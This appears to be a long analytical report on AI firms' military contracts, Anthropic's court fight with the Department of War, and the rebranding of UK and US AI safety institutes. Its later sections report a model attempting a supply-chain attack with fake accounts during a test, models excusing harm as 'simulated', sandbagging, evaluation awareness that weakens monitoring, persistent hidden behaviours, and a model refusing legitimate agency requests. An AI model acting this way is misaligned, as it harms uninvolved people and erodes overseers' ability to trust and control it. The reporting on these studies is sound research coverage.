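| Domestic surveillance | "Shall not be intentionally used" to surveil Americans | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance |
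| Autonomous weapons | Barred where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight |
| Safety settings | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google adjusts them at the government's request |

In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), Nolan reports that, according to legal experts, Google's wording on surveillance and weapons creates no enforceable obligation. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, says that if a safeguard in the model stops the government from doing something lawful, Google has to remove it. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google says it still agrees that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight.

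Google has not accepted every kind of military work. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review (Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*). This roughly matches the 2018 pledge, which distinguished building a weapon from selling a general tool to people who have weapons, but Google no longer promises to keep to that distinction.

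### Why the pledges did not last

The change in the product probably mattered most. For Maven, Google had to adapt software to drone footage, so the engineers knew what they were building and could refuse. In 2026 Google only had to extend an existing contract so that Gemini, the model it sells to everyone, could run on another network. A pledge not to build weapons has little effect on a company whose ordinary product is already useful in war, and a ban on military customers works only if every reseller applies it.

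Competition made refusing military work look pointless and then costly. Palantir had shown that the Pentagon could replace a company that left. By the time Google signed, OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and the government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused. Refusing had meant losing one contract in 2018, but in 2026 a company could also expect the government to act against the rest of its business.

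Views of China changed too. In 2019 Google could dismiss Thiel's complaint with the Trump administration's support. By 2025 Google executives were presenting national security as a reason to build AI. It is hard to say how much they believed this argument and how much they used it as a respectable justification for something they already wanted to do.

Google also had a financial reason to take military work. Although $200 million is a small sum for the company, it stood to gain more from the rest of the Pentagon's budget, which is close to a trillion dollars a year. While Greene was ending Google's part in Maven, her division was pursuing a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions.

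Google and OpenAI each wrote their own pledge and could change it. No customer, court or rival had any right to enforce it.

### What employees could and could not do

Employee protests in 2018 ended Google's part in Maven and won a pledge that lasted more than six years, but a letter from employees in 2026 did not stop the classified deal. About 600 had signed the letter when news of the deal leaked, and around a thousand eventually did, compared with more than 4,000 in 2018.

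A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened technology workers, and that after 2018 Google closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that workers used to organise. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the deal because management never announced it.

Alex Turner, a DeepMind scientist who worked on alignment, spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. He later wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner says he appealed to senior managers who had insisted that Google would not give in, and that Hassabis later maintained that the AI principles "haven't changed". A Google director left in June over the Pentagon contracts (Collins 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*), and the engineer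 Sofia Liguori resigned in October (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

Resignations can embarrass a company, but they also remove the people most likely to object next time. If safety researchers leave, the company may also become worse at making its models less dangerous. Employee pressure seems to have achieved more at OpenAI, where it coincided with boycotts and wide press coverage. The company returned to the Pentagon for stricter terms within days. In both successful cases, the public had learned the details while the company still had a decision to make.

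### The companies' case for taking part

OpenAI argues that the armed forces need strong models because potential adversaries are adopting AI, and that a developer involved in the work can shape how the military uses AI. It says it refused to improve performance on national security work by removing key safeguards. It expects its alignment researchers to improve the systems over time. It has joined a working group in which the Pentagon and the AI companies are to discuss privacy and new capabilities. It also hoped to calm the conflict between the government and the industry.

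There is some evidence that a company can change what the military gets. The Pentagon accepted the explicit rule against tracking Americans with purchased data, which it probably would not have written itself. If OpenAI's account of the "minimal refusal rates" clause is right, that is a second example.

The argument depends on what a company can still refuse after signing, and the two deals differ on this. OpenAI runs the safety software and can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. Google reportedly has no veto and must loosen its filters on request, so it can advise the government but has little power to make it follow that advice. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every laboratory, but Google accepted weaker ones two months later.

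A company also has to find out what the military is doing with its model. After an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran, a journalist asked Dario Amodei whether the attackers had used Anthropic's tools. Amodei said he did not know, although Anthropic had insisted on firmer limits than Google or OpenAI.

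## Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic could not have checked for itself how the attackers in Iran used Claude, because the military version ran on other companies' platforms and Anthropic could not see what the armed forces asked Claude to do. Anthropic's control over military use consisted mainly of two prohibitions in a contract. In early 2026 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, demanded that Anthropic drop them. In the dispute that followed, the government treated Anthropic's power to shape Claude's behaviour through training as a national security risk, and an appeals court agreed.

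### Claude Gov

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started to use Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Much of what the public knows about these models comes from Judge Lin's August 2026 ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which describes three layers of protection.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
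|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic trains it too, but tailors it to government work |
| Monitoring | Software detects harmful use as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Software gives prompts a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Usage policy | Customers accept a list of prohibited uses | The list is shorter |

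The shorter list let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence and carry out offensive hacking. It always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude would choose a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and fire.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either prohibition. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to search through Americans' messages, the model might have refused some requests because of its training, but Anthropic would probably never have found out about the ones it carried out.

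The Pentagon did not treat these terms as dangerous at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, approved Claude for sensitive unclassified work in June 2025, and signed a contract with the company worth up to $200 million in July. In August, Anthropic agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged draft contract language by email.

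On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made the demand a general policy. In the same AI strategy that ranked slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, he ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. He put the order under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

Under such a clause, the law is the only limit on use, and the Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to decide what the law allows. A court might later disagree, but only if it learned about the use, and much military work is secret.

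Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

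Amodei publicly refused on 26 February to give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the armed forces could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

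On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation, relying on two laws. The Pentagon then gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the official notice, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Reliability and the veto

In his emails, Amodei based the limits mainly on how Claude behaved in tests. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He wrote that these points came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models, not from "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise.

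Making Claude more reliable would resolve Anthropic's first set of worries but not its other reasons for keeping its limits. Anthropic thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and it said that giving up its limits would betray the purpose for which its founders had created the company.

The Pentagon could reasonably treat the two kinds of argument differently. A manufacturer usually knows best where its product fails, so a sensible buyer listens to its warnings. But whether surveillance law has fallen behind technology is a political question, and officials had some grounds for objecting when Anthropic proposed to settle part of it by contract. Anthropic could answer that nobody had to buy Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

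Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, likewise wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the department, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

Michael gave the details in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle, and wrote that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". The accusation stemmed from three episodes.

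According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since the alternative was no exception at all. But a commander under attack can't wait for a company to decide, and a right to approve each exception is close to what most people would call a veto.

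After the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor, identified in media reports as Palantir, about the use of Claude in the operation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and before the designation Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about ethics, law or Claude's competence.

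The government's lawyers also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It shows that trained refusals can interfere with legitimate government work. But the agency was using the commercial model, so the incident is weak evidence about Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency on a fix.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

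She found that Michael's main fear had no technical basis. Once Claude is running on a military system, it does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. To change its behaviour, the company must train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence against this. It stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. Any AI supplier could try that, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

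That left only the claim that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic in particular. Michael had written that the risk grew when the company began behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Judge Lin took this and Hegseth's and Trump's posts as direct evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public statements, which the First Amendment protects.

The scale of the measures supported her conclusion. Trump's order covered agencies that have nothing to do with defence. Hegseth's covered any dealings between Anthropic and a military contractor, even those unrelated to military work, and his lawyers conceded that no statute allowed this. Anthropic estimated that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

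The Pentagon had also skipped steps that were meant to prevent misuse of the law. Its rules require the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who holds a different post, wrote it while negotiating the contract. Hegseth asserted that no milder measure would be enough, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one.

Lin thought the government's conduct contradicted its fears. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for companies essential to national defence, Michael had nearly reached a deal the day after the designation, and officials were still discussing work with Mythos. The contradiction is only partial, because a buyer can badly want a product and still think it dangerous on the seller's terms, and the Act would have changed those terms. Michael's email is harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because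 an official who expected sabotage would probably not have been close to signing a contract with the company.

The ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. Lin held that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but had broken the law by going much further.

### Training as manipulation

Anthropic had to bring a second case because Hegseth had also used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under that law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

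On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The 2018 law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation, so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use.

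Anthropic argued that the definition covers only hostile acts. The majority disagreed, relying on dictionary meanings in which "manipulate" is to arrange or control something skilfully and "deny" is to decline to allow it, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. Neither word requires a bad motive. Katsas had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic shaped Claude with noble intentions, but he wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

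On this reading, ordinary safety training can count as manipulation, and the judges cited Anthropic's own descriptions of its work as evidence. The company trains Claude to follow a constitution, a set of principles it writes. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told the court that this training leads Claude to balance helpfulness against avoiding harm, and to respect values such as privacy and political freedom. Amodei had written that it gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic offers such statements as reasons to trust Claude, but the majority took them as proof that the company can decide what Claude will refuse to do.

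The fact that Anthropic could not touch a model already in service did not change the majority's mind. Its reasoning went roughly as follows.

1. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each version.
2. AI improves quickly, so the Pentagon will need new versions. It "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".
3. Every new version gives Anthropic another opportunity to change what Claude will and won't do.
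4. The Pentagon therefore faces a risk even without a back door or an off switch.

Lin replies that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. That is a good answer for crude changes, such as a model suddenly refusing to analyse satellite photographs, but a weaker one for subtle changes. In Anthropic's own experiment, hidden harmful habits survived ordinary safety training, which suggests that a determined developer could build in behaviour that a customer would struggle to find or remove. The Pentagon was right that testing cannot rule out such behaviour.

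But the same reasoning applies to OpenAI, Google and xAI, which also train their models and will also supply new versions. Anthropic differed in openly refusing a contract term, which is poor evidence that it planned to tamper with a model in secret. A company with such a plan would do better to sign the contract and keep quiet. Signing would not have removed the danger either, because it would not have changed Claude's weights. The government told Lin that it feared hidden changes regardless of its contractual rights.

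A more modest version of the majority's argument is easier to defend. A supplier that cares enough about two limits to lose a large contract over them may well train its next model to respect them. The Pentagon might then discover at a bad moment that the model refuses some tasks, even if no one meant to deceive it. But it could have dealt with that danger by choosing another supplier in the usual way. The majority answered that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to a slow inquiry into every use of Claude by every major contractor.

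### The dissent and the two laws

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the majority had read the verb "manipulate" in isolation. It comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, so she took it to mean something similarly underhand. In her view, Congress had not meant the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

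The two courts were interpreting different statutes, which accounts for part of their disagreement.

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 for the Pentagon | The 2018 act, which covers federal agencies generally |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Final, catch-all verb | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
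| Chance to respond | Should have come before the designation | Could come afterwards |

The majority said that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older, narrower law, so both rulings could be correct about what the statutes mean. The wording of the 2018 act partly supports both sides. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", and "maliciously" qualifies only one of the verbs, but most of the list describes things that spies and saboteurs do. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's own statements about the threats it had in mind support Anthropic. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains that the court turned a protection against foreign espionage into a means of coercing suppliers. Its members have an obvious interest in the matter, and it had supported Anthropic in court.

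The rulings conflict directly on free speech, although both judges relied on the same few weeks of events. In Katsas's timeline, reprinted in Reason, Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a large contract. Talks continued after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and Hegseth acted only after Anthropic rejected the term he wanted. Lin instead noted that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement.

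The timing doesn't show whether the government was reacting to Amodei's refusal of the term or to his criticism of the Pentagon's position, because both came in the same statement. Michael's memorandum is better evidence, and it supports Lin's view, because he listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the things that made it a risk. But the appeals court was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is much closer to an ordinary choice of supplier than the sweeping bans Lin reviewed. Those bans more clearly suggest a wish to punish. Henderson did not address motive, because she would have struck down the exclusion under the statute alone.

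The courts also disagreed about procedure. The 2018 act normally requires notice before an exclusion but allows a delay for urgent national security reasons. Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the Pentagon sent Anthropic its reasons on 19 March, more than two weeks after the designation, and reaffirmed its decision on 3 June. The majority held that any earlier mistake was harmless because Anthropic had by then had its chance to object and had failed. Lin, ruling on the other designation, found that an earlier hearing could have mattered, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about remote access.

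### Replacing Claude

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the decision threatened every defence contractor (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, and thinks a rehearing is likely. The request was still pending in late November.

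Until a higher court intervenes, Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and from Hegseth's order that contractors stop all dealings with the company. The appeals ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work on them.

The Pentagon has meanwhile gone ahead with replacing Anthropic's models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by 11 September the Pentagon was ready to move all its classified AI work off them by October and had begun deploying frontier models tuned for military use. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites a BBC report from early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but fell behind because Claude was part of so many systems, including the Maven Smart System, where it sorted and analysed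 intelligence. Google, OpenAI and xAI took on more of the work. It is less clear what has happened to the Pentagon's use of Mythos, which began only after the designation.

The armed forces spent about seven months, some of them at war, relying on a product that Hegseth had called an urgent risk. This suggests that the Pentagon expected Claude to keep working during that time. It doesn't prove that Hegseth was insincere, because removing intelligence software during a war has its own dangers.

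### Whose values a model carries

For about a year, Anthropic worked for the military and kept its limits. Those limits were more secure in a contract than Google's were in its published principles, because the Pentagon had agreed to them and Anthropic could not change them alone. But the arrangement could continue only if the Pentagon was willing to renew it. Once the Pentagon decided to sign only "any lawful use" terms, and had other companies ready to accept them, Anthropic had to give up its limits or lose the Pentagon as a customer.

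The refusal kept Claude out of the two uses but probably did not prevent them, because the Pentagon now relies on suppliers with weaker terms. It may have done some good indirectly, because the public quarrel drew attention to OpenAI's deal and probably helped make that deal's surveillance terms stricter.

The appeals ruling could make such limits harder to keep, even for companies the Pentagon likes. If OpenAI controls its own safety software, as it says, it can interfere with a model in military use far more easily than Anthropic could with Claude Gov. Under the majority's definition, that ability is a means of denying the Pentagon a function, whatever OpenAI's motives. OpenAI's main protection is that the Pentagon is satisfied with it, and a future secretary who wanted looser settings could remind the company what happened to Anthropic.

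Choosing a more obedient model is still a choice about values, because a developer has to train obedience too. A developer who trains a model to have "minimal refusal rates" has decided that the user's judgement should nearly always prevail. If all such training counts as manipulation, every supplier manipulates its model, and the secretary decides which kinds to tolerate. Alignment researchers ask whose values a model should follow, and the Pentagon's position is that the chain of command should decide this within the armed forces.

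The case for that answer is good, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. But armies do not demand unconditional obedience from people. American soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, and a model trained to do the same would be compatible with a policy of "any lawful use". Such a model might still fall under the majority's reading of the 2018 act, because its developer would have trained it to deny its user a function, and the reason for doing so does not matter under that reading.

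## Government safety institutes that became security institutes

A government that doubts a developer's account of its model can run its own tests, as the Pentagon did with each version of Claude. Britain and the United States set up civilian institutes for such testing in late 2023 and called them AI safety institutes. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the names and tied the institutes more closely to defence and intelligence agencies.

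### What the institutes were for

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the British body the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test the most advanced models, do its own research and share its findings. The first tests were to cover four areas:

- *dual-use capabilities*, such as helping someone to hack computers or make chemical weapons
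- *societal impacts*, including biased answers, discrimination, manipulation and effects on democracy
- *system safety and security*, meaning how easily someone can get round a model's safeguards
- *loss of control*, including whether a model can deceive the people running it, copy itself or resist attempts to stop it.

The institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe, and took no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Security was part of its job from the beginning. Its founding paper argued that only governments could run tests that involve national security, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge.

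The American institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. Its job was to define the risks of AI systems and offer guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models together and exchange staff and findings. By the end of that year they had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

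### The new names

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute's partners would include the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence, and the National Cyber Security Centre. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", yet Kyle promised its work "won't change".

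Ten days later, in a statement reproduced in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed bias and discrimination among the subjects of the first tests. Kyle did drop bias, at least on paper, and it matters in war because a system that wrongly associates certain clothes or neighbourhoods with fighters could get civilians killed. He kept loss of control, warning that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

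The American mandate changed more. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would work on testing methods with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, compare American systems with those of adversaries and look for back doors in foreign models. The statement's list of duties also includes opposing "burdensome" regulation by other governments and helping to secure American dominance of international AI standards, but it does not mention loss of control.

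Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the change as continuing a core mission under a new name (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie is right that the same agency still does the testing, but Carvao describes the whole mandate better, because opposing foreign regulation and securing dominance over standards do nothing to make a model safer. These goals also give CAISI a reason to be lenient with American models, since a damaging finding would help their foreign competitors.

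### Published research before and after

The British promise that the work would not change is easier to check, because the AI Security Institute has kept a dated list of its posts since February 2024. None of the roughly 25 posts from before the renaming is mainly about bias or discrimination, so Kyle dropped a subject that the institute had hardly discussed in public. Its May 2024 technical update covered hacking, chemistry, biology, the ability of models to act as agents, and safeguards.

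The institute continued to study society's use of AI under its new name. It has since published studies of how chatbots persuade people, whether they misinform voters, and whether they disclose that they are AI when asked. It has also published more on crime, as Kyle promised, including fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse, and much more on hacking.

The institute has also expanded its work on loss of control. Within two months of the renaming, it published a paper on evaluating "control" measures, which are meant to keep an AI agent from doing harm even if it is misaligned. It later compared ten ways of detecting "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and examined whether models would sabotage safety research. In February 2026 its Alignment Project announced grants to 60 research projects, with total funding of £27 million from the institute and its partners.

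In July 2026, during one of the institute's routine evaluations of hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. Its targets were real people who had nothing to do with the test. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that the model submitted malicious code to a software project and made fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The institute says no harm resulted.

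*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often. The researchers advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model says it believes the situation is simulated, since that belief can serve as an excuse.

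A second study concerns monitoring, in which software, often another language model, reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning to block harmful steps. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that make monitoring possible and found many of them weakening, some faster than expected. One difficulty is that models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour in those tests weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

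These are ordinary alignment studies, and a body still called a safety institute would have published them too. The institute went further on 29 November, when it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to warn that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it, though the institute was highly uncertain about this. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

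So the British institute kept publishing alignment research after its name changed. The effect on its unpublished work is unclear. Kyle named the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a partner, but none of the posts describes a project with it or a test of AI in military use. Either little came of the partnership or its results are secret.

In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested unreleased American models. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it worse at hacking than the leading American models. One assessment does not establish a pattern, and testing foreign models is sensible if people at home use them, but Lutnick had also asked for this comparison with adversaries.

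### An accepted rate of failure

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety organisations had already changed the meaning of "safety" by borrowing engineers' language without their methods. They say this makes untested models appear to meet military standards, and so helps bring them into military use even though they fall below the standards long applied to nuclear plants, aircraft and weapons.

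Those standards begin with a decision about how much harm is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West trace the approach to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. In Starr's approach, experts estimate how often a system will hurt people, and society decides, through its political institutions, how much of that risk to accept in return for the benefits. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of everyday risks that people already accept.

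Engineers can then work out how often each protective part may fail. One common scale, the safety integrity level, rates functions such as an emergency shut-off by how often they fail when needed.

| Safety integrity level | Permitted failures when needed | Trials without a failure needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | about 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 3,000 |
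| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | about 30,000 |

The last column follows from simple probability. If a system fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials is about 5%, so after 300 clean trials one can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. This holds only if the trials resemble real use, and war creates conditions that nobody tested. Engineers therefore also analyse how a design could fail, which is hard to do with a neural network.

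The Pentagon calls the whole process test and evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that it does its job where people will use it, without unacceptable risk. Both require a stated purpose. An aviation regulator, for example, certifies a particular aircraft design against particular rules. A software supplier might similarly state that its product finds vehicles in daylight video of open country and misses no more than one in a hundred. Testers could check that claim, but an army that wanted to use the software at night or in a city would need new tests.

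The evidence goes into a "safety case", a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that Google DeepMind uses the term for something that helps set a target, when a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target set by someone else. They also object to claims such as that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", because nobody can check them without a definition or a number.

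A capability test, by contrast, measures whether a model can do something at all. Mythos Preview took over the British institute's simulated network in three of ten attempts. Those three successes mattered because an attacker can keep trying, but a commander who depended on the model would care more about the seven failures. Its 27% failure rate on the expert hacking challenges is low enough to alarm a defender but too high to qualify for even the lowest level in the table.

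In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into harmful answers so that the developer can repair its safeguards. The results can't show how often the model will fail in ordinary use either, because the testers look for the hardest inputs they can find. Khlaaf and Myers West add that the repairs have often proved brittle.

A model could therefore pass every test for dangerous capabilities, because it cannot provide useful information about viruses or exploits, and still misclassify ambulances as army trucks.

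### How far the critique holds

Khlaaf and Myers West are right about the standards, and their distinction would improve most arguments about military AI. Their claim about cause is harder to support. They point to Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to find ways of evaluating general-purpose models for defence. It adopted capability tests, and the Pentagon then replaced it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". But there is little evidence that officials bought models because they mistook such tests for proof of safety. The Pentagon later accepted the danger openly, without needing borrowed vocabulary, when it wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment.

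The British institute is also a poor example of the confusion, though Khlaaf and Myers West list it among the bodies that took an approach like Task Force Lima's. It said from the start that it would not declare systems safe. Its 2024 definition of a safety case, an argument that a system is safe "within a particular training or deployment context", is close to the engineers' own. It lacks an accepted rate of failure, but by Starr's reasoning a technical institute should not choose one by itself.

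Khlaaf and Myers West also call worries about models' autonomy and intentions speculative. They wrote that in April 2025, and it is harder to defend now that a model has attacked real people during a government test. They define safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, "including due to the system intent itself", and by that definition the July incident was plainly a safety failure. The engineers' methods would have been useful there too, because a routine hazard analysis covers what happens if the system under test reaches the outside world, and the institute had run its test with internet access switched on.

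### What security agencies can offer

Defenders of the closer ties can reply that a purely civilian body would know less and have less influence. Some of the knowledge it would lack is secret, such as the answers to a good test of nuclear expertise, and some comes from watching real attackers. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. A testing body that learns how those attacks worked can measure the skills that criminals and foreign states use.

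Security agencies also have authority. The British institute needs a company's cooperation to see its model before release, whereas in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to obtain new safeguards from Anthropic in under three weeks.

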